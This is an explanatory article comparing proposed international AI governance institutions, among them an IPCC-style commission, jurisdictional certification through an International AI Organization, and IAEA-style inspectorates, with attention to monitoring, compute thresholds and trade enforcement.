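# International AI institutions proposed by safety researchers: the roles of states, scientists and companies

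## Four international bodies and who would run them

International AI institutions are organisations through which countries would together study, regulate, inspect or build advanced artificial intelligence. Most are still only proposals. Interest in them grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and within a year *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new bodies. Many came from researchers worried about severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which could pose serious risks to public safety.

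*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) begins its case for international action with the fact that people in one country can use, or be harmed by, a model that a company trained in another. It pointed to existing systems that could reinvent dangerous chemicals or help write malicious software. A country with strict rules for its own developers would still be exposed to models from elsewhere, so national regulation might not protect even its own residents.

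Competition makes this worse. A government that regulates alone may fear handing the lead to a rival, and opponents of regulation were already making that argument in 2023. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, describes states with economic reasons to "undercut each other's regulatory commitments". Companies can also avoid strict rules by moving to a more permissive country. Another argument concerns the benefits of AI. Conflicting national rules hinder trade, and many poorer societies lack the computing power and training to use advanced AI.

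None of this shows that a body of states could do the job. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that private firms make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, which safeguards to use, and when to release it. States still have strong powers, such as control over markets and over exports of advanced chips, but any design has to explain how governments' decisions would affect what companies do.

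### Legal forms, roles and a test case

The proposals use three legal forms. An intergovernmental organisation has states as its members, and their representatives make its decisions. Lawyers sometimes use the broader definition in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), which allows an international organisation to have other members besides states. A public-private partnership has companies, charities or other non-state members on its governing board alongside governments. In a multistakeholder body, governments, companies, technical experts and civil society all help make the rules, and no group decides alone. A partnership can also be multistakeholder, since the first term describes who sits on the board and the second describes how rules are made.

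You can't tell from an institution's legal form who does its work. Somebody has to set the rules and supply the technical expertise. Monitoring means checking whether a company or country follows the rules, and enforcement means penalizing those that don't, for example with a fine, a trade ban or a sanction.

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these roles. A company trains a frontier model and skips a required safety test. Who finds out, and who can penalize the company if its own government would rather ignore the violation?

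### Eight functions

Ho and ten co-authors first listed eight functions that might be needed, sorted into two groups, and then outlined four model institutions that could carry them out.

| Group | Function | Proposed body |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and diffusion | Conduct or support AI safety research | AI Safety Project |
| | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI |
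| | Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| | Distribute AI and enable access to it | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Rulemaking and enforcement | Set safety norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| | Help countries implement the standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| | Monitor compliance, including by audits and licences | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
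| | Control inputs such as computing power, data and models | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

In 2023, existing bodies covered only part of this list. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was working on shared principles, and two international standards organisations had begun work on technical standards. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting sales of chips or chip-making equipment to China. Ho and colleagues found little implementation support, oversight or certification.

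### The Commission on Frontier AI

The Commission would be an intergovernmental body that convenes experts to assess what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and how governments might manage them. It would not write rules or inspect anyone. The main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments commission and endorse assessments of climate science. One recent IPCC assessment was written by 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers.

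Scientists write the IPCC's reports. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists who drafted it check that every change still matches the underlying report. On paper, a government can argue over how the summary words a finding but cannot insert one that the report contradicts. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without negotiating the wording, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). De Pryck, who observed the panel's sessions between 2014 and 2022, writes in *Governmental Approval* that governments also decide beforehand whether to produce a report and on what timetable.

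Ho and colleagues want a similar buffer between experts and politicians, with many regions represented in the Commission's decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in its working groups. Their main doubt is whether this would protect the experts from political pressure. Member states nominate the IPCC's experts, but a mature scientific discipline helps those experts resist such pressure. In 2023, there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, and experts disagreed about basic matters such as whether AI could cause human extinction. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, add that experts had cooperated internationally for decades before the IPCC was created, and that AI has had nothing comparable.

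If more countries help to choose the experts, more countries have reason to trust the result, but the experts may find it harder to agree on contested questions. The Commission is the least demanding of the four ideas, and Ho and colleagues judge its aim worthwhile in most circumstances. But they concede that a broadly representative Commission might not reach consensus, and that looser advisory panels might cope better with the pace of change. Governments have nevertheless set up something similar, a UN scientific panel on AI that first met in July 2026.

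### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

The Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help countries put them into practice and perhaps check compliance. Its precedents include the UN's civil aviation agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ho and colleagues leave open whether states alone would run it or share that role with other stakeholders. It might monitor compliance by itself or with industry groups.

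How much the body would monitor is also undecided. In the weakest version, developers or countries would report on themselves, much as countries do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A stronger version would check whether each country has adopted good regulation and applies it, roughly as the international aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies do. In the strongest, inspectors would look for the large data centres where companies train frontier models and inspect them on site.

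The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to consent. They may fear that inspectors will pass secrets to an adversary, or that other members will cheat undetected. Ho and colleagues note that negotiators struggled to agree on verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention. They hoped that automated monitoring could examine large training runs without exposing secrets. Nearly three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) listed their proposal among several that depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run complied with the rules. The objection is serious for data-centre inspections but matters much less for self-reporting or checks on national regulators, which mostly need documents and cooperative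 officials.

Wide membership also slows negotiation. International standards usually take a long time to negotiate, while a frontier model may be outdated and widely available within a year. Ho and colleagues suggest that a smaller group, either the states with frontier developers or like-minded states with relevant expertise, could deal with urgent risks first. But countries left out of the early decisions may be harder to bring in later.

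Ho and colleagues suggest that states might join to get money and technical help, to gain access to AI systems or computing power reserved for members, or to avoid import restrictions on AI from countries that the Organization has not certified. Roberts and colleagues argue that rivalry between states makes new international bodies for AI harder to set up. The United States and China both treat AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American chip controls were damaging the prospects for cooperation. Roberts and colleagues would put most of the effort into coordinating and strengthening existing institutions.

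The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Ho and colleagues say only that the Organization may be valuable if the risks are global and no country can protect itself by technical means alone, and they admit they do not know which procedures would be both legitimate and effective. Much of the disagreement is about whether governments will come to see the danger as serious enough to set aside their rivalry. Roberts and colleagues note that agreement about the threat from nuclear weapons helped the atomic agency gain its powers, and they saw no such agreement about AI.

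### The Frontier AI Collaborative

The Collaborative would be a public-private partnership that buys or develops advanced AI and shares access with societies that commercial developers serve badly. Ho and colleagues take Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, as one model for it. Gavi pays for vaccines in lower-income countries and is legally a Swiss foundation, not an intergovernmental organisation.

Gavi's board has 18 seats for institutions and constituencies, nine for independent individuals and one for its chief executive. Donor governments hold five of those 18 seats and recipient governments another five. Vaccine manufacturers have two, one for companies from industrialised countries and one for companies from developing countries. The other six belong to three international agencies, the Gates Foundation, civil society and research institutes.

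Manufacturers on Gavi's board could vote themselves money, and the alliance took some years to settle what to do about it. *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2025), a chapter on the alliance's history, recounts that in 2011 the board sent the manufacturers out of the room before discussing which new vaccines to fund. The manufacturers complained that the board was losing useful knowledge about production. Under the practice that followed, any member that might receive funding from a decision may speak and answer questions but may not vote. An AI body could copy this practice to draw on companies' expertise without letting them vote on their own funding.

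Money still buys influence at Gavi in another way, because donor governments divide their five seats according to how much each has pledged. The United States lost its seat after withholding funds, Devex's *Scoop* reported.

A Collaborative could also use Gavi's purchasing methods. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a scheme for pneumococcal vaccines. Participating manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to sell the vaccines for no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they received an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth. A Collaborative could offer AI developers a similar deal, for example for models that work well in commercially neglected languages.

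But software access alone does little for a place without reliable internet or trained staff, and Ho and colleagues question whether the Collaborative would do more good than other development programmes. They also worry about misuse. A vaccine is of little use to an attacker, but a model that finds security holes so they can be fixed can also find them for someone planning a break-in. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude some states or admit only those that accept safety rules. Ho and colleagues conclude that it may be a viable way to spread benefits, but that it is unclear whether it could hold powerful AI on behalf of many countries without spreading dangerous systems.

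### The AI Safety Project

The last model, the Safety Project, is a large research collaboration on making AI reliable and hard to misuse, with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as a precedent. Unlike CERN, it need not be intergovernmental. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead it at first, with broader membership later.

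The research body's weak point is that companies own the models it would need to study. Researchers with deep access could copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or learn enough to rebuild it, so developers have good commercial reasons to refuse such access. Ho and colleagues propose restricting membership and limiting what each researcher can see. Some work, such as designing safety tests, only requires sending a model questions and reading its answers. Research into a model's inner workings needs the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest system.

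They also worry that the Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building frontier models, and suggest joint appointments as a remedy. They leave open whether the Project would be the best way to pursue safety research.

### How much belongs to states, and who wrote the plan

Only the Commission is firmly intergovernmental. Companies could sit on the Collaborative's board and take part in the Safety Project, and they might help make or monitor the Governance Organization's rules. Ho and colleagues do not say whether existing organisations should do this work or governments should create new organisations. They also write that they do not claim their grouping is the most promising.

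Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was at the University of Toronto and also a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came from universities and research institutes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that technology companies control the data that researchers need and fund much of the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the major American universities in its sample. Both give reason to ask whether the authors' company ties shaped the design, but neither is evidence about this particular paper.

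The joint paper treats companies mostly as partners and proposes nothing as strong as what one co-author, Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard, had called for in *Wired* three months earlier. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Desperately Needs Global Oversight* (2023), a short notice of her article, describes the problem as one that no government or company can solve alone. According to Maas and Villalobos, the article called for a body that AI companies would fund without conditions and that could make binding decisions, even halting the use of a model.

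Knowing who employs a proposal's writers is a poor guide to how strict it will be. OpenAI's leaders called in 2023 for an international authority that could inspect AI systems and restrict their deployment. Companies would also hold the models and much of the expertise no matter who had written Ho and colleagues' paper. The paper's milder tone may reflect employers' interests, a compromise among eleven people, or the fact that it surveys options rather than campaigning for one. A more useful criticism, which doesn't require guessing at motives, is that the paper would let industry groups help with monitoring but includes no rule like Gavi's to keep them from judging cases in which they have a stake.

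### The skipped test

Suppose the Governance Organization exists and the hypothetical company's home country has joined. The Organization's members, advised by technical experts, have agreed on a standard that requires the test, and the home country has written the standard into national law.

If monitoring rests on self-reporting, the breach may never be discovered, because the company that skipped the test also writes the report. If the Organization reviews national regulators, it might discover that the home country never asks developers for test results, but probably long after the model's release. Data-centre inspectors could detect the training run, which would prove that the company had trained a large model, but they would still need its test records to learn that it had skipped the test.

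Once the breach is known, the home country's regulator would fine the company or block the release. The second group of functions has "enforcement" in its title, but none of its four functions involves imposing a penalty. If the home government does nothing, the Organization could withdraw its certification, if it issues one, and other states could then refuse AI imports from that country or cut off its access to computing power. Those states would have to be willing to give up products that their own businesses may rely on. The restrictions would also affect every other developer in the home country, including those that ran the test.

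## Certifying countries instead of companies

Ho and colleagues did not settle how closely their Governance Organization should monitor anyone. A month later, in August 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) worked out one of the options in detail. Three of its twelve authors had also worked on the earlier paper, and two others worked at Microsoft. The later paper proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Under this scheme, called jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would approve a country's system for regulating AI, and a country without approval would lose trade.

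The proposal covers only civilian AI. It excludes anything a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues start with civilian AI because companies were building most of the leading models and arms control tends to be slow.

### How the system would work

The IAIO would first write minimum standards with national regulators and companies. These could be quite narrow, covering threats to public safety, which all countries have an interest in preventing, but not issues they disagree about, such as privacy.

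Each country would then write the standards into its own law and set up a regulator to apply them. The IAIO would check whether the country has passed the law and can reliably enforce it. The national regulator would license, inspect and punish companies.

The certificate gets its value from trade, because certified countries would refuse AI products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. The ban could cover any product developed with such AI, not just chatbots. Certified countries could also stop selling specialised chips and AI models to uncertified ones. Each country would restrict trade under its own laws, because the IAIO would have no power to impose a ban.

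In the basic version, countries can choose whether to adopt the trade rules, which creates a free-rider problem. A country that bans a neighbour's AI products loses some business, while every other country shares the safety benefit without losing any. Each country would therefore rather leave the ban to others, and often no country imposes one.

A stronger version makes the trade rules a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from an uncertified neighbour would then risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement becomes the default, and countries that want to avoid it have to change the rules jointly. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that agreements with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That result may partly reflect which subjects countries are willing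 to sign such agreements on.

The stronger version is also easier to break. If a country with a very large market leaves and loses its certificate, every remaining member has to stop importing its AI, and the larger the market, the more this harms them. Some members might then leave too, or insist on making the trade rules optional again. Trager and colleagues think the departure of a few key markets, or even one, could set off a cascade of these reactions that reduces the agreement to its weaker version or makes it collapse.

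The United States is the obvious concern, because other members could hardly pressure it by threatening to withhold chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, compared with about 10% to China.

Trager and colleagues admit that the stronger version would take more political will to launch. In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, three of them (Trager, Kreps and Harack) go further by making the import ban one of the standards. They suggest that a few major players could start the regime and draw in everyone else through their trade rules.

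### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each state oversees its airlines and airports and publishes the results. ICAO doesn't ban planes itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses whether a country meets ICAO's standards. If the country falls short, the US can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum.

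Countries that fail can also get help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits countries in a similar way and also has no enforcement powers of its own. Countries face pressure to comply because ports can turn away or detain ships from those that fall short.

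The third precedent, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), deals with money laundering and terrorist financing. It checks countries' laws against 40 recommendations and assesses whether their systems achieve 11 defined outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to judge outcomes too, since a country could pass a good AI law without enforcing it.

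In support, Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. They also note that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure isolates the effect of certification. Aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years, and Trager and colleagues give much of the direct credit for safety to national regulators, regional bodies and the industry. Nobody can reliably measure how much money criminals launder, so it is hard to tell whether complying with FATF's recommendations reduces it. These cases are better evidence that an international auditor can have real influence without any power to punish, provided that large markets act on its findings.

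### What a national regulator would license

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of national rules, with numbers meant only as examples. A company would need a licence to develop and deploy any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion calculations. Before training, it would tell the regulator about its data, methods and hardware. The company or an outside evaluator would then assess the model's risks.

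AI companies that train on a large scale would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and their record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips would need a licence too, and would have to account for the chips they buy, protect models from theft, refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model. A developer renting computing power would therefore need its supplier's help to hide a large project from the regulator.

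These numbers quickly became outdated. In mid-2026 Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the example threshold. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a single data centre could repeat the training of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, more than twenty times a month.

A threshold raised high enough to spare ordinary developers could miss some of the most capable models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. A commenter pointed out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that the very largest may have used more. Trager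 and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold as algorithms became more efficient. They also suggested measuring a data centre by its total computing speed instead of its chip count, and watching for developers who split a training run between sites.

### Keeping inspectors at home

An inspector who needs close access to a model for a safety test might learn about an algorithm, a way of preparing data or the settings of a training run. Some scholars believe states have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn one another's technological secrets. Trager and colleagues think leaks would be likely if international staff inspected the leading AI companies. Under their design, countries such as the United States and China would each inspect their own companies, and the International AI Organization (IAIO) would see information about how each country regulates.

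The people who write the standards could still expose a company's secrets. If a company found a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the computing power, the IAIO ought to lower its compute threshold, but explaining why could tip off the company's competitors. Regulators could partly avoid this by comparing the computing power used to train various models with the models' test scores, which would show that training had become more efficient without revealing how.

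Other standards, such as a test of whether a model will give instructions for terrorism, require little secret information. For standards that require more, Trager and colleagues would copy the atomic agency's handling of national intelligence, where a few staff see the material, sign nondisclosure agreements and face punishment for leaks. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining it, although other states would then have less reason to adopt it. Trager and colleagues expect these measures to help but not to solve the problem.

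Some countries could not afford a competent AI regulator. The IAIO would monitor companies in these countries if their governments asked, and the governments would keep the power to punish the companies. This would be cheaper than building a new agency, and outsiders might trust the results more. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who said an elevator sign would be less credible if it said the owner of the house had done the inspection.

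His point counts against the rest of the design. An outside check would matter most in the countries with leading AI companies, but Trager and colleagues expect those countries to do their own inspections.

### Who would run the IAIO

Trager and colleagues argue that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have broadly similar interests in aviation and nuclear power, but less similar interests in AI. They are therefore unsure whether the IAIO should be a UN agency like ICAO. It could instead be an independent non-profit, like the body that manages internet domain names, or a public-private partnership like Gavi. Private bodies tend to act faster, while broad intergovernmental ones have more legitimacy. The paper leaves the choice open in its main text, but describes the IAIO as an independent non-profit in a box summarising the scheme.

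The proposed IAIO's board would include states at the frontier of AI, other states, technical experts and civil society. That mix would make even a non-profit IAIO a public-private partnership.

Frontier states might get reserved seats. The atomic agency reserves seats for the ten countries that its outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology, so the seats can go to different countries as technology spreads. Companies would help write the standards but are not listed as board members. Trager and colleagues use the Forest Stewardship Council to show how a standards body can guard against capture by industry. The council certifies wood and gives its environmental, social and economic members equal voting power. They do not say how the IAIO would divide its votes.

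### Whether countries have regulators to certify

In 2023 Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading AI states had begun to regulate, and thought that systems combining licences and legal liability would probably follow. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys governance elsewhere as of July 2026. It covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Only 22% of the 382 provisions it found were in binding law. Half the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own, although EU law applies in two of these, France and Germany.

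Binding duties on developers to evaluate their models are even rarer. Schwab and colleagues find them only in the EU and South Korea in their detailed count, and count only the EU's in their abstract. Eleven jurisdictions have an official body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit.

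The rules also differ where they exist. EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can contest this. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds two further conditions. Many recent Claude models would apparently fall outside the Korean category.

The study leaves out American and Chinese law, which would matter most for licensing frontier developers. It also covers only what the rules say, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", even though it has no legal force. An IAIO that looked only for statutes would therefore fail Japan, even though companies there might meet its standards in practice.

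To address patchy regulation, Trager and colleagues propose starting with a small group of countries, helping others build regulators, and offering the monitoring service to those that can't. They noted that 52 governments had negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944. They hoped governments would agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit, but it is still a proposal three years later.

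### Trade bans on software

A foreign airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can stop it, but a model is a file that people can copy across a border or use remotely over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and say export controls will have to evolve. Technical marks can help show where a digital file came from. But the ban also covers products that companies made with AI's help, and a customs officer looking at a car can't tell which model wrote its software.

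The import ban should work reasonably well on companies that want to sell openly in large markets, because they could lose access to those markets. It would do much less about models that anyone can download. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The ban might keep such a model out of commercial products, but attackers could still download and run it.

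Chips are easier to stop, though not easy. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

Trager and colleagues think trade law would permit the bans, though they note that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let countries restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protectionism. The restrictions might also have to be judged necessary, based on how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. An agreed international standard would strengthen the legal case for the bans.

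They expect the bans to pass if they are effective at reducing the risks. That condition is important because a ban that stopped cars and office software but allowed downloads would be harder to defend as necessary.

### Governments and their own companies

A certified country could still favour its own companies by keeping its strict law and enforcing it gently.

Trager and colleagues reply that a government that goes easy on one company risks the foreign sales of all the others, and that companies under strict rules have reason to want equally strict rules elsewhere. They add that a suspicious state could run its own assessments, as the American aviation regulator does, and that the IAIO could track who owns AI chips. Members might also make trade depend on letting outsiders monitor companies, but Trager and colleagues think this would be controversial and might make the IAIO's certificate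 less valuable. All of these would put more pressure on a medium-sized exporter than on a country with a huge home market and most of the chips.

One alternative is to certify the AI systems themselves. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends that accredited independent bodies do this, with countries recognising one another's certificates. A careful developer in a badly regulated country could then keep selling abroad, whereas under the IAIO it would lose its foreign markets just as careless developers there would. Part of this system already exists, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether their national accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement. But the certifiers might need the kind of access to leading models that Trager and colleagues want to deny to foreigners.

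### When the company skips its test

Suppose the hypothetical company's home country is certified by the IAIO and legally requires the test before release. The national regulator should notice the problem first, because the company must submit an evaluation to it. The regulator could then refuse permission to deploy the model or fine the company.

The IAIO has no inspectors at the company. If the government tells the regulator to ignore the missing test, the IAIO might still hear about it from a whistleblower or another government, or find a gap in the regulator's records at the next audit. If the country had asked for the monitoring service, IAIO staff could have discovered the missing test themselves, but they would still have needed the home government to punish the company.

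The country might keep its certificate after one skipped test, because certification depends on its regulatory system as a whole. Trager and colleagues do not say how many failures would lead the IAIO to withdraw it, and a warning could come first, as with FATF's grey list. If the IAIO did withdraw the certificate, other members could close their markets to the country's AI, and under the stronger version they would have to. By then the model might have been on sale for months. The home government could also avoid the IAIO's rules by bringing the company's next model under its direct authority as a military project.

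## A nuclear-style inspectorate and a CERN-style laboratory

The IAIO would leave each country to inspect its own AI companies. Other proposals would send international inspectors to the companies, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends them to nuclear plants. Still others would have governments train frontier models together in a laboratory modelled on CERN, whereas the AI Safety Project would mostly study models that companies had built.

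### How the IAEA divides its authority

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its members are states, and 35 of them sit on its board. Some board seats are reserved for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects states to the rest. The agency's professional inspectors visit nuclear sites, and analysts compare their findings with the state's declarations and with outside information such as news reports.

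If a country breaks the rules, the board can report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can't punish anyone itself, as *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out, so enforcement depends on the Council and on individual governments. This would be awkward for AI because the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies, are permanent members of the Council and could veto penalties against themselves.

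Exporters also put some pressure on countries to accept the agency's checks. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members limit the nuclear material and processing equipment they sell to countries that don't.

### Who would be inspected, and who would punish

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post called "Governance of superintelligence". They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. This authority would inspect developers' systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The post did not say which states would control it, or who would punish a company or government that refused to cooperate.

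In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, help spread the benefits of AI, and monitor companies and their data centres. Belfield contrasts monitoring companies with the IAIO's approach of certifying states, but places the two approaches on a spectrum.

The agency would start with light monitoring, checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and were following them. Later it might send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor would learn nothing about what it was computing. On-site inspections would come last, and might only check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since the IAEA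 had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

As punishment, members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would stop selling large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. This would not require a Security Council vote. The threat is serious because chips go out of date quickly and a handful of companies, all in the United States or allied countries, control the supply chain. Belfield considered smuggling a minor problem, but the trade data on chips passing through Malaysia make this look optimistic.

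Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. The United States and China distrust each other, China objects to the existing chip controls, and the allies fear Chinese espionage. The inspectors would therefore have no access to companies in the second-largest AI power. Belfield argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls do not.

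The plan also includes a US-led public-private partnership to train frontier models. Allies and companies would share the cost, but the US government would make the main decisions and the others would probably have no formal vote. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme and argues that partners would still have influence because they could leave. Belfield ranks the partnership above purely private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The inspectorate could oversee the partnership, but American allies would then be policing a project run by the US government.

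Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give China a central role instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades, because they think such AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either side could refuse.

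To make the limits enforceable, members would have 120 days to register any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research, because limits on computing power alone would gradually stop working as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year.

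The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would propose rules and coordinate monitoring, but either country could veto its decisions. Surprise inspections of suspicious sites would require the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

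The Council could demand more monitoring, require a country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that saying this openly strengthens deterrence and helps prevent abuse. But the threat seems unlikely to work against a nuclear power. They also accept that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty.

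### Which IAEA tools could work for AI

Some of the IAEA's methods don't need a treaty. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes and looks for AI equivalents. It considers how difficult each equivalent would be technically and politically, whether several countries would have to cooperate, and how soon it could start. The answers vary widely from tool to tool.

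The most promising option is a database of public information. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and analysts correct the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from governments or companies, so Krawec considers this highly feasible.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Developers already publish documents describing their models' abilities and risks, and could add incident reports or detailed results from attempts to make a model misbehave, but they would have to agree to this. Inventories of data-centre hardware get the lowest rating. They would be modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA, and would require a central body with the power to demand them.

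These are Krawec's judgments, not the results of trials, but the pattern is plausible. The tools that are easiest to copy depend on information that companies have already published or are willing to share, so they would not reliably expose a company that skipped a test and kept quiet about it. Krawec takes no position on whether the world should have an IAEA for AI, but recommends comparing several sources of information, as the IAEA does.

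### What happens after inspectors find a violation

Wasil's main doubts are about enforcement. After whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, the IAEA investigated, found a violation and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The deal still depended on American politics even though the inspectors had done their job.

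The other two cases come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a similar structure. It suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but the OPCW opened no official investigation. Wasil still thinks that inspections provide valuable evidence and that even an agreement that later breaks down could give researchers decades to work on safety.

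Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote about the same problem in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while Iran was being bombed. He supports an AI agency modeled on the IAEA and thinks AI chips are easier to track than nuclear material. But war broke out even though the IAEA had access to Iran and its main findings were widely trusted. An inspectorate can't tell governments what to do about a country that refuses to follow the rules.

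Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but not the largest thousand. They might also miss a company switching off a safety feature that was slowing it down. The Iran deal was designed to leave about a year between Iran deciding to build a bomb and having one, which would give diplomats time to respond. Brundage thinks the warning time for AI could conceivably be hours or less, though nobody knows.

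Belfield had already replied to three criticisms of the nuclear analogy. One was that countries don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about that of nuclear weapons. Belfield sees considerable agreement that frontier AI could threaten national security, and expects safety tests to supply better evidence. That may be enough for countries to share test results, but accepting foreign inspectors would require much more.

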